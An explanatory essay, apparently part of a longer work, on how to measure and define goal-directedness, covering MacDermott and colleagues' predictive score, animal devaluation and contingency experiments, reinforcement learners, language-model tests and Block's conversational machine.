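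For a single decision, each model policy chooses an option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When the rationality parameter β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, it approaches perfect choice. Because β is fitted to the real system, the units of utility don't affect the score. Doubling every utility halves the best-fitting β. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would make the same mouse look more goal-directed.

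### The mouse's score

Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has a β of about 0.69, which makes it choose the cheese with a probability of 0.8 as well. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the calculation is:

- Model's average accuracy: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.72
- Random guess: log 0.5 = −1
- Score: −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−1) = 1 bit, the maximum for a single two-way choice. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the same two mice are 0.19 and 0.69.

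The arithmetic is the same as for Dennett's noisy frames of dots. Knowing that the mouse likes cheese shortens the description of each trip by 0.28 bits, just as knowing the pattern of bars shortens the description of a frame. The score can also be treated as a weight of evidence. Ten trips by the 80% mouse typically give 2.8 bits, which makes its behaviour about seven times as likely if it is a fairly reliable cheese-seeker as if it is tossing a coin. Ten trips by the perfect mouse are about a thousand times as likely if it always seeks cheese as if it is tossing a coin.

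Because evidence accumulates across decisions, a system that makes more decisions, or has more options at each one, can reach a higher score. To compare two systems, a researcher therefore has to give them the same task.

### A mouse that always goes the wrong way

Suppose the mouse's sense of smell is reversed, so that it smells the cheese on the left when the cheese is on the right. It follows the smell and never gets any cheese. It still scores 1 bit for the real cheese, the same as for the place where it takes the cheese to be.

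This follows from a deliberate choice by MacDermott and colleagues to allow β to be negative. Their model mice therefore include some that do worse than chance, and the worst of these predicts the misled mouse perfectly. They reason that the score measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental, and that always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always finding it. Similarly, a frame of dots in which every dot is wrong is a perfect negative of the picture, and just as easy to describe. They also mention a variant that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than random.

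| Mouse | Trips that reach the cheese | Score for the cheese | Score in the signed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed sense of smell | 0% | 1 bit | −1 |

The two scores for the misled mouse must be equal in a two-way choice, because going where it smells cheese is the same event as missing the real cheese. With more options, the scores differ. If there are four corners and the mouse always smells cheese in the corner opposite the real cheese, it scores 2 bits for going where it smells cheese, the maximum for a four-way choice, but only 0.42 bits for the real cheese. The best model based on the real cheese can predict that the mouse will avoid that corner, but not which of the other three it will choose.

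Even the signed variant does not show why the mouse goes the wrong way. The mouse may be wrong about where the cheese is (a failure of identification), know where it is but choose badly (a failure of evaluation), or want to stay away from it. The policy is the same in all three cases, so any score that depends only on the policy is also the same.

MacDermott and colleagues' formula leaves out the mouse's beliefs, since it calculates expected utility from how the environment really works. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) interpret a system by ascribing to it both a goal and a belief about its environment. They call an interpretation permissible if the system's behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal in that environment. The misled mouse can be interpreted as seeking cheese, because its behaviour would be ideal if cheese were wherever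 it smelled it. It can also be interpreted as avoiding cheese, with accurate beliefs about the real world. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. They regard having several as a strength, because the intentional stance leaves the observer a choice.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers often don't know which utility function to test. They can then choose some target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and search for the utility function over those variables that scores highest. A utility function that values every outcome equally scores 0, because it fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing.

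The score depends heavily on the variables chosen as the target. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the cheese but 1 bit for ending up on the left. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, because one can always invent a utility function that rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. A better target for a coding agent might be something its actions affect, such as whether the program passes its tests.

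The score also does not separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it scores at least as highly for the intermediate thing as for the final one. For instance, a system that can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow will score at least as highly for tomorrow's state as for next week's. An observer can therefore gather evidence without waiting a week, but a high score does not show that the system values the target for its own sake.

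MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on a cliff that runs along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They first tested agents that usually made the best move but sometimes made a random one. With 10% random moves, the agent scored 2.4 for the task's real utility function, and with 90% it scored almost nothing. (The scores add up over many moves, so they can exceed 1.)

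A search over other utility functions gave the agent with 10% random moves a score of 26.1, about ten times as high. This is probably because the model policies make serious mistakes much more rarely than minor ones, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to take it over the cliff as anywhere else. A utility function that treats the cliff as less bad would predict such an agent better. An observer who adopts the highest-scoring goal could therefore mistake random errors for an unusual preference.

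The second experiment used agents that behaved optimally, but made the goal larger. The agent scored 37.8 for a one-square goal but only 18.9 for a four-square goal, because more policies would reach the larger goal and success was weaker evidence of aiming at it. For the four-square goal, the search found a utility function with a score of 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one it had been optimal for. For the one-square goal, the search averaged 34.3, below the known goal's 37.8. It can miss the best utility function, so its scores are lower bounds.

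The scores describe only the situations a system meets. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in the first move and end up in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate real goals from ones that happen to predict well in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

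### Comparing goals with mechanisms

A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping the temperature right, because the score only compares the goal's predictions with random guessing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had earlier set a harder test in *Agents and Devices*, which compares a goal-seeking explanation with a mechanical one. They moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The triangle could be a "device", whose next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, or an "agent", which takes the shortest route to one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. They gave each explanation a prior probability of one half and used Bayes' rule to update on the triangle's path. When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, it was almost certainly a device.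 When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple reflex would rarely have got there. Random movement fitted both explanations badly, but came out as 92% likely to be a device.

This comparison is closer to Dennett's reason for rejecting the lectern, that people could already predict it without ascribing beliefs to it. But its result depends on which explanations the observer includes. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might describe the triangle that follows walls as wanting to avoid them, a goal that was not among their four. They present the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

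### Five objections

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise MacDermott and colleagues' measure in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, mostly by changing the story of the mouse.

If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect, so the mouse scores 0 here. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They acknowledge the score of 0 in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The behaviours do score equally, but they all score 0, which is the right result for a measure of evidence. The example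 does show that a mouse could want cheese very much and still score 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, warning that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

A stone that craves cheese cannot move, so its behaviour is both random and optimal, and it scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard say the stone does not itself threaten the measure, and they use it to introduce the next case.

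In the black hole example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the proof covers this case, because the mouse's choice does affect its route. MacDermott and colleagues state the result for decisions that have no causal influence on the utility, and one could draw the causal diagram here with or without that influence. But their proof requires only that every policy achieve the same expected utility. When that holds, the only model policy is the random one and the score is 0. The mouse can score higher only if the utility function also depends on something else, such as how soon it falls in, which would be a different goal. Later measures that compare a system with its own capabilities, instead of with chance, offer another way to handle such cases.

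Any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that there is no general way to tell which version a system has. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If it has only ever met cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" predict its behaviour equally well, so they score the same. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the score depends on which variables an observer chooses and how finely they divide the outcomes. In their own experiment with the four-square goal, the narrower goal scored higher than the one for which the agent was optimal. A researcher can settle a particular case by offering the mouse both cheddar and brie, but the objection stands because someone can always add another condition that nobody has tested.

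Rajcic and Søgaard consider two mice that smell the same cheese and decide at the same time where to go, each taking the other's decision into account. They represent this as a diagram in which each decision influences the other. The measure cannot handle such a loop, and the methods they consider for removing it take exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss interacting agents. But if the mice really move at the same time, neither can respond to the other's actual move, so the loop disappears.

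*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows how to model a game of this kind, in which two people choose simultaneously between the opera and a football match. The loops in the model connect only the players' strategies, because each player's best strategy depends on the other's. The solutions are the pairs of strategies that are best responses to each other. An observer who wants to score only one mouse could also treat the other's policy as part of the environment. That would work as long as the second mouse did not change its habits in response to the first. If it does, the score for one fixed environment may poorly predict what either mouse will do next. The objection therefore identifies a serious practical limit on measurement, though it does not show that measurement is impossible. MacDermott and colleagues expect that the calculation may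 be intractable in large problems even with one agent.

### Is the measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue similarly that whether a system is an agent depends on several choices by the observer, including where to draw its boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. One of their examples is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which an observer could describe as its goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

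A measurement can depend on a choice of framework without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, observers who agree on the environment, the options and the utility function will all calculate 0.28 bits for the 80% mouse. The analogy is imperfect because physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, but no rule converts a score for cheese into a score for cheddar or for avoiding hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard are right if they mean that a system has no single degree of goal-directedness independent of such choices.

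A search for goals can fail, at least when the observer chooses the target in advance. A mouse that decides by tossing a coin scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese, however much the observer expects it to be hungry. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new level by treating the country as a single agent. When the countries used median voting, the errors were 89% smaller than those of a baseline that assumed nothing would change. When each country let a random citizen decide, the errors were 9% larger than the baseline's, so treating those countries as agents did not help. But an observer who picks the target after seeing the behaviour can always find a utility function that fits.

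Dennett could accept all of this, since he allowed that two patterns in the same behaviour can be equally real. On his view, it is a fact about the mouse that "it wants cheese" predicts its trips with a score of 0.28 bits, and this remains true even if another goal also scores well. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided researchers make their assumptions explicit. This is close to the position of MacDermott and colleagues, who hold that the score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

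## The view that a goal requires passing both tests

A record of a mouse's movements cannot show why the mouse always avoids the cheese. Psychologists face the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food, so they change what the lever does, or how much the rat likes the food, and see whether the rat's behaviour changes.

The strictest behavioural view of goals relies on experiments of this kind. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that beliefs and desires explain an animal's action only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief about what it causes and a desire for that outcome. On this view, an action that depends on only one of them is not goal-directed, however purposeful it looks.

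The argument grew out of dissatisfaction with Dennett. In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) pointed out that Dennett assumed some animal behaviour should not be described in terms of beliefs and desires, but gave no adequate way to tell which. Such a description is not justified just because it comes naturally, since people also see intentions in films of moving triangles and circles. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) add that even sunflowers turning towards the light invite this kind of explanation. They think nobody can credibly claim that beliefs and desires are real without specifying when it would be wrong to ascribe them.

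### The belief and desire criteria

The main rival explanation of purposeful-looking behaviour is habit. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by, for example, pulling a string, and placed food in view outside (Blaisdell, 2017, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). At first the cats clawed and bit at everything. They escaped faster over repeated trials, but Thorndike concluded that they never understood why the string worked. In his view, reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a movement, so the cat pulls the string out of a habit that the food helped form, not because it expects food.

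Some behaviour fits this account well. Dennett expected a mouse to take an extra step if someone moved the bar it had learned to press. But when Carr and Watson shortened a maze alley in 1908, their well-trained rats ran into the end wall.

Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, give two criteria that distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. The desire criterion requires the action to depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome, and the belief criterion requires it to depend on the causal connection between the action and the outcome. An animal that meets both criteria combines its desire and belief in a simple practical inference: it wants food, pressing the lever brings food, so it presses the lever.

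The belief criterion mainly tests identification, in particular whether the animal knows what its actions would cause, and the desire criterion mainly tests evaluation. The match is imperfect because an experimenter can see what an animal knows only if the animal acts on it. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* lists three possible sources of failure: not knowing what an action causes, not registering the outcome's value, and not combining the two. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that people can know what an action does without behaving accordingly.

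### Making the reward unattractive

Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. The experimenter first trains a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter pairs the food with a mild toxin so that the rat associates the food with nausea. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but doing so no longer delivers anything.

A rat that was pressing because it wanted the food should now press less. A rat pressing out of habit should press as much as before, because nothing has weakened the connection between the lever and the movement. The experimenter has to withhold the food during the test, since otherwise the rat could learn that pressing now leads to food it finds nasty.

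In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran two such experiments with hungry rats. Each rat earned one food by pressing a lever and received a second food for free. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then used illness to give the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food, so only the experimental group disliked the food that pressing used to bring. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

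Colwill and Rescorla made the test more specific in 1985. Blaisdell reports that their rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After one reward had been paired with a toxin, the rats did less of the action that had earned it, but not less of the other. General malaise or a dislike of the apparatus would have reduced both actions. Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result without a toxin, by letting rats eat one of two flavoured foods freely for an hour before the test.

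A rat can fail the test for reasons other than habit. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that have worked for sugar solution while hungry and are now thirsty. The thirst changes their behaviour only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Similarly, most devaluation experiments work only if the rat tastes the food again after the illness. Blaisdell says some early experiments failed to find the effect because they omitted this step.

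The amount of training matters too. According to *Investigating habits*, rats that have only recently learned a task respond to devaluation, as one would expect if practice gradually turns an action into a habit. The same movement by the same animal can therefore start out goal-directed and later become habitual. Dickinson and Pérez hold that the two systems jointly control behaviour, so a movement can also be partly both. Adams and Dickinson's rats kept pressing to some extent after devaluation, and Dickinson suspected that this remaining pressing was habit.

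### Making the action useless

Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. After an animal learns to earn a reward by performing an action, the experimenter starts to deliver the same reward whether or not the animal acts. An animal that acts because it believes the action brings the reward should then act less, even though it likes the reward as much as before.

Psychologists measure how much difference an action makes by subtracting one probability from another:

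ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat has a 50% chance of getting a pellet if it presses the lever in a given ten seconds and no chance if it does not. ΔP is then 0.5. The experimenter can reduce ΔP to zero with free pellets, or make it negative by giving pellets only when the rat does not press, which psychologists call an omission schedule.

| Arrangement | Chance of food if the rat presses | Chance of food if it does not | ΔP |
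|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Degraded contingency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Omission schedule | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Free food might also make an animal less active by filling it up or distracting it. *Controlling one's world* describes an experiment with marmosets that controls for this by using two actions, each of which earns a different juice. When one juice is given free, the action that earns it becomes pointless, but the action that earns the other juice is still worthwhile. The marmosets responded less when the action was pointless, and so counted as goal-directed.

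Animals can pass one test and fail the other. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, researchers gave some rats MK-801, a drug that can interfere with a memory after the animal has recalled it, and gave others salt water. The rats given salt water responded to changes in the reward's value and to changes in whether their action produced it (the contingency). The drugged rats still responded to value but seemed less sensitive to contingency. They may have been reacting to cues associated with food, since such reactions also weaken when the animal no longer wants the food. For this reason, Dickinson and Pérez require that a change in the reward's value affect the action because of what the action causes.

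### Animals that chase their food away

Wayne Hershberger built a runway in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as a chick, but twice as fast. If the chick ran towards the bowl, the bowl receded, and if the chick walked away, the bowl caught up with it. The chicks kept running towards the bowl and got the food only about 30% of the time.

The chicks clearly valued the food, but this explains why they ran towards the bowl only if they also believed that doing so would get them the food. Their experience in the runway repeatedly gave them evidence against that belief. Heyes and Dickinson therefore conclude that the approach is not goal-directed. Their conclusion is about this action rather than the animal, so a chick could still act on its desire for food in other ways.

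The alternative explanation is that chicks approach anything that signals food, regardless of the outcome. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, provide evidence for such a tendency. They force-fed chicks from hatching and never let them approach or touch food or water themselves. The chicks still approached a lit key and directed feeding or drinking movements at it when it had been paired with food or water, but not when it had been paired with sand. Reward could not have taught them to do this, because they had never been rewarded for approaching anything.

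The belief criterion requires an animal's behaviour to change once it has had the relevant experience. It does not require every belief to be true, so a rat does not fail if it has had no chance to discover that someone disconnected the lever. The dung beetle fails because it continues the same routine after losing its ball. More controversially, a system that never corrected its mistakes in response to experience would also fail, even if it chose well given its beliefs.

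The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby has made a similar argument about people. According to *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021), she grants that a false belief can be a reason for acting, but thinks that an account of agency also needs to include people's knowledge of how to bring things about. An agent with only false beliefs about this could try to do things, but would not control what happened.

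### Allen and Bekoff's objection

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can settle whether an animal has a particular belief or desire. A researcher who gets an unexpected result can always keep the explanation and revise some other assumption, for example about what else the animal believes. Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests took too little account of how animals evolved and live in the wild.

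Heyes and Dickinson reply that they never claimed a single experiment would be decisive. The thirsty rats were their own example of how a test can mislead. But they think that researchers must be willing to give up an explanation at some point, and that this is unusually hard with explanations in terms of belief and desire, because one can always add another belief.

Allen and Bekoff's defence of the chicks illustrates the difficulty. They suggested that getting food 30% of the time might sustain a chick's belief that approaching the bowl works. If so, the chick has a false but understandable belief and acts sensibly on it.

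Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and so pecked at the signal. They then put the pigeon on an omission schedule, in which any peck cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing and eventually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say such cycles often continue indefinitely.

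If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. Instead, the free food made the pigeon start pecking again. This is strong evidence against Allen and Bekoff's explanation for the pigeon, but less direct evidence against it for the chicks, which were a different species in a different apparatus.

Allen and Bekoff also questioned whether beliefs must affect behaviour through practical inference. A predator may have a mental image of its prey that guides its search, and a bee may have a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know that such a state represents something to the animal, unless the animal can use it to act rationally. Evolution can produce reflexes that look rational in ordinary conditions, so success in the wild doesn't show that an animal is acting rationally. They conclude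 that researchers can distinguish such reflexes from rational action only when the usual connection between action and outcome no longer holds.

The underlying disagreement in Allen (2001), *Intentionality*, is about method. Allen thinks it is a mistake to define mental representation before doing the experiments, just as chemists would have gone wrong if they had defined gold by its colour and hardness before they understood atoms. He would use philosophical theories to suggest experiments, then revise the categories in light of the results. On that approach, devaluation and contingency tests are still valuable, but an action that failed one of them could still count as goal-directed.

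### Reinforcement learners

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Some of these systems learn only how valuable each action is in each situation. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how the best-known method, Q-learning, does this. The system stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to the following error:

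R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Credit for a reward gradually passes back to the earlier actions that led to it.

A robot at a junction can turn left to dock A, where it gets a reward of 10 for charging, or right to dock B, where it gets 6. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, training will give the left turn a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right turn a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the robot will turn left.

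To run a devaluation test, an engineer switches off dock A, places the robot directly on it and lets it learn that charging there is worth nothing. The engineer then returns the robot to the junction. The stored value of turning left is still 9, because the robot has not turned left since the dock stopped working, so it turns left again and fails the test. Only this trip produces an error, of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. If the robot corrects half of each error, the value of turning left falls to 4.5, and next time it turns right.

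Other systems keep a model of their environment and use it to work out the value of an action when they need it. Liljeholm gives the standard formula:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [r(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to the new situation s′, r(s′) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all the situations that might result. Liljeholm suggests that the rewards correspond roughly to desires and the probabilities to beliefs about what actions do. A robot that plans this way has the information that turning left leads to dock A and that dock A is now worthless. It calculates a value of 0 for turning left and 5.4 for turning right, so it turns right on the first trip and passes.

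The contingency test separates the two kinds of system less sharply. If rewards start to arrive whatever a Q-learner does, the stored value of doing nothing will rise until acting has no advantage. A Q-learner would also do better than the pigeon on an omission schedule, because it would learn that pecking earns nothing and waiting earns food, and would keep waiting. It can fail the test Adams and Dickinson's rats passed and pass the one the pigeon failed, so a researcher who ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how the system works.

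Even a perfect planner will show no effect of devaluation if its actions all have the same consequences. If both turns led at random to either dock, switching off dock A would give the robot no reason to prefer either turn. Liljeholm measures how much the consequences of two actions differ, regardless of how much the agent values them. By this measure (with logarithms to base 2), turns that lead to different docks score 1 and turns with identical consequences score 0, so devaluation can reveal a preference between actions only where the score is above zero.

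### Butlin's levels of agency

The philosopher Patrick Butlin would count the Q-learner as an agent even though it fails the devaluation test. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to something in its environment through an internal state correlated with that thing. For example, a bird may learn to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system reliably indicates them and pecking at them has been rewarding.

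Butlin thinks this theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to label photographs through internal patterns correlated with pandas and other objects, so it would be an agent by Dretske's test. But during training it received the correct label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. It has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. A reinforcement learner can learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward because the action leads to a situation where rewards are available. Butlin thinks this sensitivity to an action's consequences makes the learner a minimal agent.

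Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds a higher level. Systems that use a model of the environment to search through possible futures are capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. His account therefore distinguishes three cases:

| System | Can learn to act for later rewards | Adjusts at once when an outcome loses its value | Butlin's description |
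|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Does not apply | Has a function but is not an agent |
| Q-learner | Yes | No | Minimal agent |
| Reinforcement learner that searches a model | Yes | Yes | Can act for reasons |

Butlin disagrees with Heyes and Dickinson about whether the link between an action and its outcome must be part of how the system works now. Butlin allows the link to lie in the system's history, as when the robot turns left because left turns led to rewards in training. By Heyes and Dickinson's standard, such a robot is like Thorndike's cat, whose habit exists because of the food but operates without any expectation of it. Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different predictions. A developer who knows that a system is a minimal agent can tell what its training favoured, but not whether it will stop when the outcome is no longer worth having.

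By Butlin's standard, a language model trained only to predict the next word resembles AlexNet, because its training specifies the right answer each time. Further reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could make it a minimal agent. But researchers cannot tell from its training method whether it would pass a devaluation test, so they have to run one. Unlike the robot at the junction, a language model can read that dock A is broken, and it might then turn right without retraining.

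### Changing the decisive fact for a language model

Arghal and colleagues ran a maze experiment that resembles a contingency test. They removed a locked door but left its key in the maze. The agent mostly passed, since it usually left the useless key alone.

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) tested on a much larger scale whether an agent's choice depends on the fact that should decide it. Each trial described an event and asked the model for one of six responses, such as choosing option A, deferring, or vetoing the action. Jia changed the decisive fact in some trials and an irrelevant detail in others. Jia fixed the right response in advance and hid it from the model. The score was the proportion of correct responses when the decisive fact changed, minus the proportion of unnecessary changes in response when only an irrelevant detail changed.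 A model that responded at random, or often changed its response because of irrelevant details, would score badly.

The main tests used four open-weight models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one version of Mistral. Each produced 126,000 scored responses. Accuracy was almost always higher when the decisive information was present than when it was removed or replaced with information from a different event. In the strictest test, removing only the decisive information reduced the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. Removing it less thoroughly had lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points on average across the four models, so the result depends on removing every trace of it.

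Two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max, were right every time they saw only the decisive information. But when that information came from another event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it in 95.8% of trials and Qwen3-Max in 53.3%. A simple check that the information belonged to the current event cut both figures to 3.3%. This looks more like a problem with identifying relevant information than with evaluating it.

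These results are weaker evidence of goals than the rat experiments. In the test that gave a model only the decisive information, that information included a code for the correct action, so the model could succeed by following an instruction. The trials also gave the model no outcome to value, so Jia could not devalue one. A thermostat's behaviour also follows the decisive fact. Jia explicitly declines to claim that the models are agents.

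The score nevertheless helped predict performance on a more realistic task. Jia gave six AI models 300 reports of software bugs and asked which files needed changing. A model succeeded if one of its three guesses named the right file and it broke no constraints. It did not have to fix the bug. Without the score, a statistical model that used information such as the AI model's confidence ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87.3% of the time. Adding the score raised this to 93.5%.

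In a closer counterpart to devaluation, an experimenter would give an agent a task with several steps and tell it partway through that the result is no longer wanted. An agent that was working towards the result should drop the steps that served only that result and continue with any that served another purpose. As with the lever and the chain, the test needs to check that the agent continues with those other steps, because an agent that stopped everything might just be obeying a cue to stop. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and maintain information about their goals.

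### Five criteria for oversight

The Functional Intentionality Test, a 2026 proposal for deciding how much oversight an AI system needs, uses five criteria: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. It scores how far a system behaves like an intentional actor and makes no claim about consciousness. If one takes the criteria in their ordinary senses, they correspond to the two parts of rationality as follows:

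| Criterion | What it concerns | Part of rationality it mainly probes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether behaviour serves some outcome | Evaluation |
| Foresight | Whether the system anticipates what its actions will do | Identification |
| Volition | Whether it selects and carries out actions itself | Evaluation |
| Temporal commitment | Whether it keeps pursuing an aim over time | Evaluation |
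| Coherence | Whether its actions and aims fit together | Evaluation, but a changing picture of the situation can also make behaviour look incoherent |

Of the criteria, only foresight is mainly about identification, so a system that steadily pursued one aim based on a false picture of the world could do well on most of them. Heyes and Dickinson would not let strength in one area make up for failure in the other. But separate scores may be more useful than their yes-or-no verdict for deciding how closely to supervise a system, since a persistent system that misunderstands its situation can do a great deal of damage.

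Temporal commitment can also conflict with the desire criterion. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food that now disgusts it is persistent, but out of habit. Commitment is evidence of a goal only if it is to the outcome rather than the action. An evaluator can test this by making the usual action useless and seeing whether the system finds another way to the same result.

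## The view that goals require the right inner states

Representationalists think that no behavioural test is enough to show that a system has goals, even a demanding one such as whether a rat presses a lever less once its food has become unpleasant. On their view, a system wants something only if it has an inner state that represents what it wants and helps to produce its behaviour. Two systems could then behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them had goals.

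### Block's machine

The best-known argument against purely behavioural tests comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block criticised defining intelligence by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code by responding to keywords such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considered a better definition that needs no judge, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of messages.

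He then described a machine that meets this definition. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers records every one in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a message, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

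Block wrote about intelligence, but the machine raises the same problem for goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants her nephew to visit and steers every conversation towards persuading him. The machine will do the same. If someone types that the nephew has already arrived, it will drop the subject, just as a rat stops working for food it no longer wants. Attributing Bertha's desires to the machine will predict its behaviour well, and a measure that depends only on a system's policy, such as MacDermott and colleagues', will give the machine and the aunt the same score. Interpretationism therefore seems to imply that the machine wants the nephew to visit.

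Block's conclusion is weaker than representationalism. He accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, and he does not say which inner states intelligence requires.

### Replies to Block

The machine could not exist in practice. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence is supposed to say what intelligence is. This is a good reply to someone who defines goals by successful prediction, but it matters much less to someone who treats successful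 prediction as evidence of goals, since nobody will ever meet such a machine. One could also change the definition to exclude systems whose search grows exponentially, but Block points out that this would make the definition depend on inner processing, as he argues it must.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of how it processes information, not because of its linguistic behaviour. Block considers one behavioural difference, which is that the machine runs out of replies when the recorded hour ends. He answers that people also have a limit, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years, and that programmers could prepare a table for any length they chose.

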